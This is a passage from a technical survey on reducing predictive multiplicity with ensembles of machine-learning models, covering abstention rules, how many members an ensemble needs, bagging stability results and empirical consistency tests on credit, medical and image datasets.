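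The remaining disagreement is among models that nobody deploys on their own, and the two sides differ on whether it matters. Cooper and colleagues treat it as evidence of how strongly the training procedure supports its answer. On this view, if a third of equally legitimate training runs give the opposite prediction, the defendant has been given only a weak justification, and a vote that hides the split doesn't strengthen it.

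However, an answer can be very accurate even when its vote share is modest. In Breiman's calculation, the better answer came up in only 60% of runs. A κ of 0.75 would reject that answer. The vote test would keep it, but would also keep the majority answer in Breiman's opposite case, where that answer is usually wrong. Neither rule can distinguish the two cases without true answers.

Super ensembling also complicates Cooper and colleagues' position, because each of its members settles its own internal disagreements by simple majority, the practice they criticise in other ensembles. If a defendant's single models split 65 to 36, the members of a super ensemble may well vote almost unanimously, and the defendant then gets a prediction instead of an abstention. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the inner vote may pick the wrong answer when self-consistency is very low, and that error may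 rise as a result. If agreement among single models is what justifies a prediction, simple ensembling is the version that measures that agreement.

They also have a technical objection about errors that are not equally serious. Black and colleagues use a definition of variance that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2000, and show that the vote test keeps this variance to at most α + β. Domingos defines the main prediction as the answer with the lowest average loss (a measure of how bad an error is) if each model's answer in turn were the truth. When all errors have the same loss, this is the majority answer. But suppose wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend has twice the loss of the opposite error. In the 65 to 36 vote for "will reoffend", that prediction has a total loss of 36 × 2 = 72, while "will not" has a total loss of 65, so the main prediction is the minority's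 answer.

This is a fair criticism of the variance result, which doesn't carry over to unequal costs. The criticism doesn't affect the theorem about the mode prediction, since Black and colleagues define the mode simply as the most frequent answer. Self-consistency doesn't need a main prediction, but costs still influence it indirectly by affecting each model's threshold between "yes" and "no".

### Matching the rule to the use

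The vote test suits uses where the main harm comes from answers that change for no good reason. A hospital that trains a new ensemble from the same data may want to be sure that patients' results won't flip, and a research group may want others to be able to reproduce its classifications. A modest majority is acceptable in both cases if the builder has checked on labelled cases that such predictions are accurate enough. The vote test also keeps coverage high in a large ensemble, which matters when nobody is available to handle the cases on which the ensemble abstains.

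The agreement threshold is the better choice when the person affected could reasonably object that many runs of the same procedure would have produced a decision in their favour, as in bail, credit and welfare cases. The builder then has to defend a particular value of κ, since no theorem determines it, and find someone who can handle the abstentions.

Requiring unanimity makes sense for a handful of models that take a lot of compute to train, such as large image networks. With five members, it gives the same result as a κ of 0.75, and on a yes-or-no question it already limits the probability of contradicting the mode prediction to about 3%. With 101 members, a single odd training run can make the ensemble abstain even when the other 100 models agree.

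A builder who wants to require a substantial majority and also allow for luck can use another result from Hung and Fithian, a lower limit on the size of the lead. From the Iowa poll, they conclude that Trump had at least 7.5% more support than Cruz. An ensemble could likewise predict only when the lower limit on the pipeline's vote share exceeds a chosen level. With 101 members and a yes-or-no question, 85 votes are enough to conclude, at the 5% level, that the pipeline gives the leading answer in more than 75% of its runs.

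All of these rules count a member that is 51% confident the same as one that is 99% confident. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) criticises vote-based measures for discarding members' confidence, and proposes a score that combines the ensemble's margin with how much each model's output varies when the input changes slightly.

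## Choosing the number of members

Each extra member makes the vote share a more precise estimate of how often the pipeline gives a particular answer. A few members are enough for most cases, but a case on which the pipeline is almost evenly split can need thousands. The right number also depends on the abstention rule, because extra members can raise coverage under the vote test but lower it under the unanimity rule.

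### How a majority vote settles

Take a yes-or-no question and an ensemble that never abstains. The pipeline gives the mode prediction for a certain case in a share p of its runs, and the ensemble has n members from independent runs, where n is odd. On average, pn of them vote for the mode prediction. The vote misses it only if bad luck removes more than n(p − ½) of those votes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, then gives

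P(the vote misses the mode prediction) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

For p near ½, this formula declines at about the right rate but overstates the probability. At p = 0.6 with 101 members, it gives a limit of 13%, while the exact probability is about 2%.

Two ensembles disagree if exactly one of them misses. If each misses with probability m, this happens with probability 2m(1 − m).

| Share of runs giving the mode prediction | Members | One ensemble misses it | Two ensembles disagree |
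|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 101 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.51 | 101 | 42% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 10,001 | 2% | 4% |

The number of members an ensemble needs depends on p, the probability that a single model predicts the more common label. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between p and one half, so if that distance is a tenth as large, the ensemble needs a hundred times as many members. At p = 0.51, the majority vote of 101 members is barely more reproducible than a coin toss.

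### Near-ties

According to *How large should ensembles of classifiers be?* (2013), most predictions settle after a few votes, but the share that needs more than T members is proportional to T^(−½) when T is large. Quadrupling the size of a large ensemble therefore only halves the share of predictions still unsettled.

The square root comes from counting the cases with p near ½. Let u be the distance between p and ½ for a case. The vote share of n members has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), and the vote matches the mode prediction 99% of the time if u is at least 2.33 standard deviations. A case therefore needs n ≈ 1.35/u² members, and the cases that need more than T members are those with u below 1.16/√T. Let g be the density of cases at ½, meaning the share of cases in a narrow band around ½ divided by the band's width. The cases that need more than T members lie in a band 2.33/√T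 wide, so they make up a share of about 2.33g/√T.

If the pipeline's vote shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, g would be 1. About 23% of cases would then need more than 100 members, and 2.3% would need more than 10,000. Many of these cases get the same answer from two ensembles anyway, by luck. Averaging the disagreement over the whole band gives

share of cases on which two ensembles disagree ≈ 0.56 × g/√n,

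or 5.6% with 101 members and 0.56% with 10,001.

This formula can help a builder choose the number of members. If 3% of held-out cases have vote shares between 45% and 55%, then g is about 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. Two ensembles of 101 members should then disagree on about 1.7% of cases, and reducing that to 1% would require nearly 290 members in each. The estimate is rough because, with 101 members, each vote share is known only to within several percentage points. It also assumes that vote shares are distributed smoothly around one half. If the pipeline is exactly split on some cases, adding members will not reduce disagreement on them.

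### Error settles before the predictions do

Many people choose the size of an ensemble by adding members until the test error stops moving. Lopes (2013), in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*, shows why that happens early. With t members and two possible answers, the expected error rate for cases of one class is

limiting error + f′(½)/(8t) + smaller terms,

where f is the density of vote shares within that class and f′(½) is its slope at one half. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while disagreement with an infinitely large ensemble shrinks only as 1/√t.

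The difference arises because, when the vote is nearly tied, a finite ensemble is sometimes wrong where an infinite one would be right, and sometimes the reverse. These flips almost cancel in the average error, leaving only the effect of the density's slope, but each one still changes someone's prediction. This is a good reason to prefer the approach of *How large should ensembles of classifiers be?*, which needs no labels and picks the size at which the finite vote matches the infinite one with a chosen average confidence. In its experiments with bagging and random forests, the right size varied greatly from one problem to another.

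The error of any one ensemble also fluctuates around the expected value, with a standard deviation of at most about f(½)/(2√t). Lopes estimates f(½) from the votes on held-out cases, which takes almost no extra computation. The bootstrap method of *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (2019) measures the fluctuation directly and handles more than two answers, but it takes much more computation.

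Someone building an ensemble of large networks may want to know whether more members would improve its accuracy before training them. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, predict the error of a large vote from only three trained classifiers. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that two members are both wrong is their average error minus half their average disagreement. The large vote's error equals that chance multiplied by a factor called polarization. Kim and colleagues conjecture that this factor stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly, and it did for all but one of the networks of this kind in their image experiments. If members err on 10% of cases and disagree on 8%, two of them are both wrong on 6%, so by the conjecture a large vote should err on at most 8%. This method forecasts accuracy but can't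 identify the cases whose predictions would flip.

### Size under the three abstention rules

Under the unanimity rule, the ensemble abstains if any member disagrees, so adding a member can lower coverage but never raise it. If each member independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, all n members agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.9, coverage is 82% with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

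Unanimity also becomes a stricter requirement as the ensemble grows. An ensemble of five accepts a case at least half the time if the pipeline gives the same answer in at least about 87% of runs. This threshold rises to 93% for ten members and 99.3% for a hundred.

The number of members affects the agreement threshold and the vote test differently. The table shows the chance that an ensemble predicts rather than abstains, with κ = 0.75 for the threshold and α = 0.05 for the vote test.

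| Rule | p = 0.9, 10 members | p = 0.9, 101 members | p = 0.6, 10 members | p = 0.6, 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 35% | 0.002% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| Agreement threshold | 74% | 92% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Vote test | 74% | Almost 100% | 5% | 51% |

With ten members, the agreement threshold and the vote test behave identically because both require nine votes, but with 101 they differ. The vote test needs a lead of roughly 2√n votes, while the expected lead, (2p − 1)n, grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds it for every p above ½. As members are added, coverage under the vote test therefore tends towards 100%, except where p is exactly ½, where the test still abstains at least 95% of the time. The ensemble ends up behaving much like plain majority voting.

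Under a fixed agreement threshold κ, coverage may rise or fall as members are added, but it converges to the share of cases whose true self-consistency is above κ. This is the only one of the three rules for which extra members make the original criterion more precise without changing it.

Abstaining also moves the near-tie problem to the threshold between predicting and abstaining. With κ = 0.75 and vote shares again spread evenly, two ensembles of 101 members would differ on whether to abstain in about 8% of cases, compared with the 5.6% on which plain majority votes would disagree. However, the two abstaining ensembles would almost never give opposite answers. The 8% shrinks only as 1/√n. Whether these differences matter depends on what happens to the abstained cases. For example, a patient may be treated quite differently if one ensemble sends their scan to a radiologist and the other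 does not.

### What bagging guarantees

The calculations so far assume fixed training data. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) study how much a bagged ensemble's average output changes when one training record is removed. Each member trains on its own resample of the data, called a bag.

Suppose the dataset has N records and each record has probability r of being in a given bag. If the members' outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the number of bags is unlimited, then for any new case, removing a record changes the average output by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the records, provided that

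δ × ε² ≥ r / (4(N − 1)(1 − r)).

The result holds for any learning method and any data, and it covers vote shares as well.

With 1,000 records and bags of 500, r is ½. Setting ε to 0.1 gives δ = 0.025, so at most 25 of the 1,000 records can each move the vote share by more than ten percentage points when removed. With bags of 100, at most two can. Smaller bags give a stronger guarantee, but each member learns from fewer records and is usually less accurate.

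A real ensemble has a limited number of bags, which adds sampling error. In this example, the proof requires about 1,015 bags of 500 to guarantee a change of no more than 0.2 for at least 95% of the records. Soloff and colleagues say that keeping the same level of stability generally takes about as many bags as there are records, which they call "typically unrealistic in practice". An ensemble of 101 may well be stable, but this theorem gives only a weak guarantee for it.

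The guarantee also holds only on average over records, because no bound for the single most influential record can be better than r without further assumptions about the learner. For example, a learner might memorise its training records, returning 1 if the case is among them and 0 otherwise. If only one record matches the case, the bags containing that record return 1 and the rest return 0, so removing it lowers the average from r to 0.

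Freund, Mansour and Schapire, in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, reached a related conclusion for a different kind of average. Their algorithm averages over every classifier of a given type, giving exponentially more weight to those with fewer training errors. Its predictions are much more stable than those of the single best classifier, and very reliable when the algorithm is allowed to abstain.

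### Stable scores, unstable labels

An ensemble's majority answer can flip even when its vote share is stable, because a tiny change near one half is enough. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) trained 1,000 small networks, each on a half-size subsample of Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training photographs of clothing in ten categories. They averaged the networks' probabilities to label 10,000 test images, then checked whether each image's top label changed when one training photograph was removed, for 500 different removals. Most labels were stable, but for the worst image the label changed in 96.6% of the removals, even with 1,000 members.

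One remedy is to return several labels when the leading scores are close. This rule, called the inflated argmax, includes a label if a small change in the scores would put that label clearly on top. In the same experiment, after every removal, each image's new set of labels shared at least one label with its original set. The ensemble returned 1.018 labels on average, and the share of images with a single, correct label fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 88.6%.

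On a yes-or-no question, returning both labels amounts to abstaining. With the setting used in the experiment, the rule abstains when the average score for the leading answer is below about 52%, which is a very lenient agreement threshold. So abstaining in a narrow band of cases is enough to keep answers from flipping between "yes" and "no" when a single record is removed. But Soloff and colleagues count two sets of labels as consistent if they share any label, so they don't count a switch from "yes" to "yes or no" as a change. It would be a change for a hospital that sends "yes or no" cases to a doctor.

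### Agreement between separately trained models

Losing one record is a mild disturbance compared with collecting the whole dataset again. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models trained independently on separate samples from the same population. They measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' numerical predictions. Their proofs start from an identity:

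D = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average),

where error means mean squared error. If averaging two models hardly reduces the error, the two can't differ much. This holds even if both are poor, since nothing in the identity requires either to be accurate.

Comparing each model with the best that a larger model could achieve turns the identity into a bound. In the table, R is the error at a given size.

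| Method | Limit on D | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking: a linear regression combines k models | 4(R at k − R at 2k), on average | The k models are independent draws from one source, and the regression weights are the best possible |
| Gradient boosting: k rounds, each correcting errors left by earlier ones | A constant divided by k, plus a term for imperfect searches | Each round finds nearly the best available correction |
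| Neural networks with n internal units | 4(R at n − R at 2n + ε) | Both networks come within ε of the lowest error that any network of that size can reach, whatever its architecture |
| Regression trees of depth d | 4(R at d − R at 2d + ε) | Both trees come within ε of the lowest error at that depth |

The neural-network condition is hard to meet because ordinary training is not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal network. The stacking result is closer to the ensembles described here, but its regression can weight members differently. For a plain average, the identity gives an exact result because averaging two ensembles of k independent members produces one ensemble of 2k. The expected disagreement between the two ensembles therefore equals 4(R at k − R at 2k).

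Eaton and colleagues advise doubling k until the curve of held-out error is flat. "Flat" should be interpreted strictly. If doubling lowers the mean squared error from 0.150 to 0.149, D can be as large as 0.004, a typical difference of about six percentage points between two predicted probabilities. A difference of that size can easily flip cases near one half.

An ensemble can perform badly even when its error curve stays flat as the number of members, k, increases. In one example, almost every model in the source is useless and a very rare one is perfect. Small ensembles will almost certainly miss the perfect model, so the curve stays flat and two ensembles agree closely while both perform badly. The error drops only when k is large enough for the ensemble to include the perfect model.

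The stacking result applies to two learners with different data if each learner splits its own dataset into k separate parts and trains one member on each part, though each member then trains on only 1/k of the records. If all the members train on one shared dataset, the result covers only differences caused by randomness in training.

### What more members cannot remove

Most ensembles share one dataset, and voting among their members can't average away the peculiarities of that dataset. In Jain and Bates's measurements, the variation due to data was at most 0.55 times the variation due to seeds. Averaging n networks with different seeds divides only the seed part by n. At that ratio, ten members would leave 42% of a single network's total variation, a hundred would leave 36%, and an unlimited number would leave 35%. Going from ten members to a hundred means training ten times as many networks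 and removes very little variation, so the effort would be better spent on collecting more data.

Resampling doesn't solve this, although it limits the influence of most single records. If a hospital's file happens to contain few young patients, nearly every bag drawn from it will too.

Voting also cannot correct faulty labels. If radiologists have recorded one type of tumour as harmless, a thousand members will learn the mistake as readily as five. Predictions also still depend on the choice of pipeline. Two developers who prefer different architectures can each train a very large ensemble and get reproducible answers, but the two ensembles can still give different predictions for the same patient.

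Adding members can make an ensemble less accurate. In Breiman's unfavourable example, where the pipeline usually gives the worse answer, accuracy falls from 42% for a single model to about 30% for a majority vote of 11 and about 12% for a vote of 101, even though the predictions become more stable as the ensemble grows.

### Stopping the count early

Training compute grows in proportion to the number of members, although members can be trained in parallel. Training all the models for the Fashion-MNIST experiment took four hours on ten processors, but the network was small. An ensemble of n members needs n predictions per case if every member votes, but voting can often stop early because the outcome is already clear.

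Soto, Suárez and Martínez-Muñoz (2016), in *An urn model for majority voting in classification ensembles*, compare the members to marbles in an urn, with a colour for each answer. Querying a member is like drawing a marble without putting it back. Once the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are members left to query, the majority can't change and querying can stop. With 101 members, this takes at least 51 queries.

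An ensemble can query far fewer members if it stops once it is 99% confident of the majority vote instead of waiting for certainty. If every possible split of 101 votes is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the full majority goes the other way is 1.3% after five identical votes and 0.6% after six, so a system that requires 99% confidence can stop at six. Across 21 datasets, random forests of 101 trees needed 51 to 77 queries on average for certainty but only 6 to 35 for 99% confidence, and the early answer differed from the full vote in at most 1% of cases. *Inference on the prediction of ensembles of infinite size* (Hernández-Lobato, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, 2011) applies similar reasoning to the answer of an infinitely large ensemble, and its method requires only independent training runs and a majority vote.

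Soto and colleagues save further queries by using the training data to estimate how the votes are likely to split. On a dataset of mushrooms, where the trees nearly always agree, their method stops after a single tree. That is reasonable for speeding up a majority vote but defeats the purpose of an ensemble that abstains, because a single vote can't show whether a particular mushroom is one of the rare disputed ones. The method also raised the error on some easy datasets, for instance from 1.05% to 1.72% on tic-tac-toe positions.

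An ensemble that abstains can still stop as soon as its final decision is certain. On a yes-or-no question with 101 members, this can happen before all of them have voted.

| Rule | Predicts as soon as | Abstains as soon as |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | All 101 members have given the same answer | One member dissents |
| Agreement threshold, κ = 0.75 | One answer has 87 votes | Both answers have 15 votes |
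| Vote test, α = 0.05 | One answer has 61 votes | Both answers have 41 votes |

Under the unanimity rule, querying can stop at the first disagreement, which appears after about three queries on average when p = 0.6. Clear cases require querying all 101 members.

Stopping at these points doesn't change any decision, because the result of the full count is already settled. But repeating the vote test after each new vote and stopping at the first pass breaks the guarantee. On an exact tie, ten members pass a single test 2.1% of the time, but they pass at least one of the tests along the way 5.5% of the time. With no limit on the number of members added, even an exact tie will eventually pass. Training extra members only for the cases on which the ensemble abstained, then retesting those cases at the same α, causes the same problem.

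Discarding members also saves memory. In *A double pruning algorithm for classification ensembles*, Soto Martínez, Martínez Muñoz and colleagues reorder 101 bagged trees, keep the first 21, and query only 5 to 12 of those on average. Their pruned ensemble was significantly more accurate than ordinary bagging. But because the 21 trees were selected, they are no longer a random sample of the pipeline's runs. Their vote share therefore doesn't estimate how often the pipeline gives a particular answer, and the vote test doesn't apply to them.

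## Testing whether disagreement has gone

The right number of members depends on how many cases divide the pipeline's models almost evenly, a number the builder can only estimate. The builder can check more directly by building the ensemble several times and counting how often the versions give different outputs for the same case. This takes many more training runs but needs no labels, because it tests only whether the predictions are stable.

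### Comparing ensembles in pairs

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a large pool of models, each in an independent run of the pipeline.
2. Draw separate ensembles from the pool, so that no two share a member.
3. Fix the abstention rule and its threshold, and run every ensemble on the same held-out cases.
4. For each pair of ensembles, count the cases on which both give the same answer, both predict but contradict each other, only one predicts, or both abstain.
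5. Report the contradictions, the joint coverage (the share of cases that both ensembles accept) and the switches (the share that only one accepts).
6. Draw new ensembles and repeat.

Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 scans trains a second ensemble of five models, which also has 80% coverage. The comparison might look like this (the numbers are again invented).

| | Second ensemble predicts | Second ensemble abstains |
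|---|---|---|
| First ensemble predicts | 742 scans: 740 with the same answer, 2 with contradictory answers | 58 scans |
| First ensemble abstains | 58 scans | 142 scans |

Joint coverage is 74.2%. The ensembles contradict each other on 0.2% of all scans, or 0.27% of the scans that both accept, but on 11.6% of all scans one predicts and the other abstains. The hospital could call its ensembles 99.8% consistent if it treats an abstention as compatible with any answer, or 88.2% consistent if it requires the same outcome from both. Only the full table shows how often each combination of outcomes occurred.

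The ensembles have to be separate because shared members make them agree. Two ensembles of 30 drawn independently from a pool of 100 share nine members on average. Separate ensembles need a large pool, since 24 ensembles of 20 members require 480 models.

### Seven datasets without a contradiction

Black and colleagues ran this kind of test on their seven datasets. For each of the five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and drew 24 ensembles of each size, which gives 276 pairs. For each of the two image datasets, they trained 200 networks and drew ten ensembles, which gives 45 pairs, although the paper reports 40. They repeated the draw ten times. The ensembles used the vote test with α = 0.05, and a case counted as inconsistent if any two ensembles made different predictions and neither abstained.

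Abstaining ensembles with ten or more members never contradicted each other on any dataset, although single models disagreed on 3.7% to 57% of cases. The table also shows results for ordinary ensembles, which take a majority vote and never abstain.

| Dataset | Cases with any disagreement, single models | Cases with any disagreement, ordinary ensembles of 20 | Abstention rate, 10 members | Abstention rate, 20 members |
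|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Census income | 8.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Seizure recordings | 6.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Clothing photographs | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The ordinary-ensemble figures come from an appendix, which gives higher single-model figures for the two image datasets, 11.3% and 6.6%. The appendix probably compares 24 models instead of ten.

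Voting alone removed most of the disagreement, and abstaining removed the rest. On the tabular datasets, the abstention rate with 20 members is close to the share of cases on which the ordinary ensembles disagreed, but that share counts any disagreement among 24 ensembles. By the square-root formula for near-ties, two particular ordinary ensembles of 20 would disagree on only about 0.6% of the Taiwanese borrowers. To prevent that, the abstaining ensembles withheld predictions for 2.3% of them.

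Black and colleagues also list zero contradictions for ensembles of five, but only because those ensembles always abstained. Five votes can't pass the test, so no pair of ensembles ever had two predictions to compare. Reporting joint coverage next to the contradictions would make this obvious.

Under a stricter test, with α = 0.01, all ten members must agree or the ensemble abstains. Abstention rose from 29.1% to 44.9% on German credit and to between 4.5% and 8.7% on the other datasets. The number of contradictions was already zero and did not change.

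The results were similar when the networks differed by one missing training record instead of by seed. The abstaining ensembles again never contradicted each other. Ensembles of ten networks abstained on 15.1% of cases in the German credit dataset and on 1.7% to 3.6% of cases in the other datasets.

The paper gives average abstention rates but not how often two ensembles accept the same people, so the number of switches between accepting and abstaining is unknown. On German credit, two ensembles of ten that each abstain on 29.1% of people could both accept 70.9% if they abstain on the same people, or 41.8% if they abstain on entirely different people. In the second case, one would accept and the other would abstain for 58% of people. The real figure is probably far lower. If vote shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second ensemble of ten would accept about a fifth of the cases that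 the first abstained on.

### Unanimous ensembles on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues tested the unanimity rule on their five collections of medical images, where the 50 models in a set had disagreed on between 1.2% and 50% of cases. They trained 1,500 models in all, 500 of them to compare network sizes. They drew two separate ensembles of two, five or ten members from each set of 50, compared them, and repeated this 100 times.

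The table gives the percentage of stable predictions, first for single models and then for ensembles of ten.

| Images | ResNet50 | GC ViT | EfficientNetB2 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3 → 99.4 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 99.7 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9 → 97.5 | 93.3 → 95.9 | 95.9 → 97.6 | 96.4 → 97.7 |
| Retinal scans | 94.6 → 96.2 | 94.0 → 96.2 | 95.3 → 97.0 | 95.9 → 97.4 |
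| Chest X-rays | 96.7 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 97.2 | 97.3 → 98.5 | 97.1 → 98.3 |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0 → 87.9 | 91.2 → 93.5 | 89.4 → 87.0 | 92.9 → 93.7 |

Stability rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, but mostly by only one or two percentage points. It fell for two architectures on breast ultrasound. These results are odd for a method that is supposed to remove disagreement. If ten models all agree on an ultrasound image, why would ten others from the same pipeline disagree with them 12% of the time?

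They don't contradict them. Suppose the pipeline answers "malignant" for an image in a share p of its runs. One ensemble of ten is unanimous for "malignant" and the other unanimous against it with probability

2 × p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is largest at p = ½ and even there is only about two in a million. Nearly all of the 12% must therefore be images that one ensemble accepted and the other abstained on. Lockfisch and colleagues describe such images as excluded, since nobody can say whether the missing prediction would have matched. But the percentages make sense only if these images stay in the denominator, and this is also why the study calls its ensemble figures conservative.

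The two numbers in each cell measure different things. The first falls short of 100% only because of contradictions, since single models never abstain. The second falls short almost entirely because of switches. On abdominal CT scans with ResNet50, contradictions fell from about 4% to almost none, so the rise from 95.9% to 97.5% greatly understates the improvement. On breast ultrasound, contradictions also disappeared, but a larger number of switches replaced them.

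For example, if 95% of runs agree on an image, two single models contradict each other on it 9.5% of the time. An ensemble of ten is unanimous on it only 60% of the time, so when one ensemble accepts the image, the next has a 40% chance of abstaining. Breast ultrasound seems to have many images like this. Allowing one of the ten models to disagree would lower that 40% to about 9%, but images with somewhat lower agreement would then switch between being accepted and deferred.

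With ResNet50, an estimated 13% to 18% of the ultrasound images switch between being accepted and deferred, or roughly 20 to 29 of the 156 in the test set. Six models agree unanimously on about 75% of the images and all 50 agree on 52%, so an ensemble of ten accepts a share somewhere in between. Each ensemble abstains on about 12% of the images the other accepts, and the estimate counts switches in both directions.

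### What a switch costs

A switch is less alarming than a contradiction, but the patient may still notice it, for instance if they have to wait for a radiologist. Black and colleagues warn that in some high-stakes settings, getting no outcome may be worse for a person than getting an inconsistent one. They expect a human or some other process to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains.

To describe these cases, Banerjee and colleagues record whether each of two systems is right about a case and whether it accepts the case or diverts it to an expert, which gives 16 combinations. On a yes-or-no question, eight of these are switches and only two are contradictions between accepted predictions.

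They assume that the expert is always right, so the effect of a switch is easy to work out. If the system that accepts the case answers correctly, the other system would only have added an unnecessary review. If it answers wrongly, that review would have caught the error. A builder who has labels should therefore split the switches by whether the accepted answer was correct.

In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, repeating this with many different seeds and keeping 100 of the models. They drew 500 ensembles at each of several sizes, from 1 to 30 members, and compared them with the full pool. Their rule for abstaining uses averaged probabilities instead of votes. It accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions from single models, about 25% from ensembles of three, and about 15% from the full pool. Ten members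 were enough for most of the improvement.

These are totals, and two systems can miss the same share of errors on different cases. Across the 16 combinations, Banerjee and colleagues found that a small ensemble typically diverted fewer correct predictions than the pool but let more errors through. One likely reason is that their rule favors predictions whose average probability is far from one half. On a near-tie, chance pushes a small ensemble's average away from one half, and a push in either direction makes the ensemble look more confident than the pool. More predictions therefore switch from diverted to accepted than the reverse, and a threshold chosen on a large pool may be too lenient for the small ensemble the builder deploys.

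The comparison with the pool also makes the larger ensembles look better than they are, because they are part of the pool. An ensemble of 30 makes up 30% of the pool, so its average typically lies about 16% closer to the pool's average than to the average over unlimited runs. Two small ensembles can also differ from each other on up to twice as many cases as either differs from the pool.

A theorem also shows that if an infinite ensemble accepts a case, a finite one with a slightly more lenient threshold probably will too. With the experiments' leniency of 0.01, and models whose probabilities all stay within 0.1 of their average, an ensemble would need about 3,000 members to bring just one of the three error terms in the theorem's bound down to 5%. Banerjee and colleagues call the bound conservative, and the support for ensembles of ten comes from the experiments.

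### What "measurable" can mean

Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that an ensemble that defers its unstable cases "eliminates measurable multiplicity". The quoted phrase could mean that two ensembles never contradict each other on cases they both accept, that a particular test found no contradictions, or that nothing arbitrary remains in the predictions. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

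#### No contradictions on jointly accepted cases

For unanimous ensembles of ten, contradictions are so rare that the claim is true for practical purposes. Smaller ensembles are another matter. Take a person for whom the pipeline answers "yes" in 60% of its runs. An ensemble of five is unanimous for "yes" with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and unanimous for "no" with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.010, so its coverage on this person is about 9%. If two such ensembles both predict, they contradict each other with probability

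2 × 0.078 × 0.010 / (0.078 + 0.010)² ≈ 21%.

| Members in each ensemble | One ensemble predicts | Both ensembles predict | If both predict, they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 43% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.8% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.004% | 3% |

Abstaining protects this person mainly by making predictions rare. The few predictions an ensemble of five makes are still fairly arbitrary, and about 12% of them differ from the pipeline's usual answer.

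An average over the test set hides this. Suppose 900 people get the same answer in every run and 100 are like the person above. Two ensembles of five would both accept about 901 people, almost all of them from the stable group, and the expected contradiction rate would be about 0.02%. That rate is correct for the test set, but readers can infer little from it about the disputed person who happened to get a prediction. Builders should therefore also report contradictions separately for cases with different vote shares in the pool.

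#### No contradictions found in a finite test

A count of zero contradictory predictions sets an upper limit on their true rate, and the limit depends on what the builder wants to generalise to. If none of the 200 people in the German credit test set gets contradictory predictions from a given set of ensembles, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1.5% of similar people would.

The evidence is much weaker for any one person. Even if all 24 ensembles predict and give that person the same answer, the 95% upper limit on the share of ensembles that would abstain or answer differently is about 12%. Comparing the ensembles in pairs doesn't lower this limit, because all 276 pairs come from the same 24 ensembles. Redrawing the ensembles adds less information than it seems to, because 24 ensembles of 20 use 480 of the 500 networks every time. For the image datasets, redrawing ten ensembles of 20 only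 reshuffles the same 200 networks.

A test can also miss contradictions because they are rare. For the person with a 60% vote share, a test with 24 ensembles of five models, each predicting only when all five agree, would reveal a contradiction about 19% of the time.

The zeros that Black and colleagues report are slightly better than their abstention rates suggest. On Taiwanese credit, the rates with 10 and 20 members both fit a density of about 0.05 for cases at a vote share of one half (the quantity g used for near-ties). At that density, about four of the 7,500 people in the test set, or 0.05%, should get contradictory answers from some pair among 24 ensembles of ten. This rough estimate assumes that vote shares are spread smoothly around one half, but it is a reason to read "zero" as "very few".

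A builder with a large pool can estimate how many contradictions to expect, even when they are so rare that the count is zero. If 300 of 500 models answer "yes" for someone, the vote share is about 60%, give or take four points, and the formula above gives the chance of a contradiction. Adding these chances over all the test cases gives the expected number. The same method works for switches and for the other abstention rules.

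#### Nothing arbitrary left

Neither study supports this reading. Lockfisch and colleagues note that any estimate of multiplicity is too low unless it covers all the plausible models. Both studies varied only the seed or a single training record, so neither compared ensembles built on separately collected data. To find out whether a patient's result depends on which patients were in the training file, the hospital would have to build its second ensemble from different records. It could, for instance, split the file in two and train one ensemble on each half. Each would then be trained on less data than the real ensemble, so the test would probably overstate the disagreement.

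The decision to abstain can also be arbitrary, as the ultrasound images show. Contradictions can also disappear while wrong answers shared by all the ensemble's members remain.

Two models that make the same prediction may rely on different inputs. Black and colleagues also compared feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. They used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. In the German credit data, two models shared on average only about 1.35 of their five most important features for the same person, compared with 1.0 for two different people scored by one model. On the seizure recordings, the overlap between models was 0.6, slightly less than the 0.7 for different recordings scored by one model.

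Agreement on answers can't rule this out. Black and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no classifier there is another that gives the same answer for every input but has almost entirely different gradients. The second classifier's gradients can match those of any unrelated function, under mild conditions, except in an arbitrarily narrow strip around the boundary between "yes" and "no".

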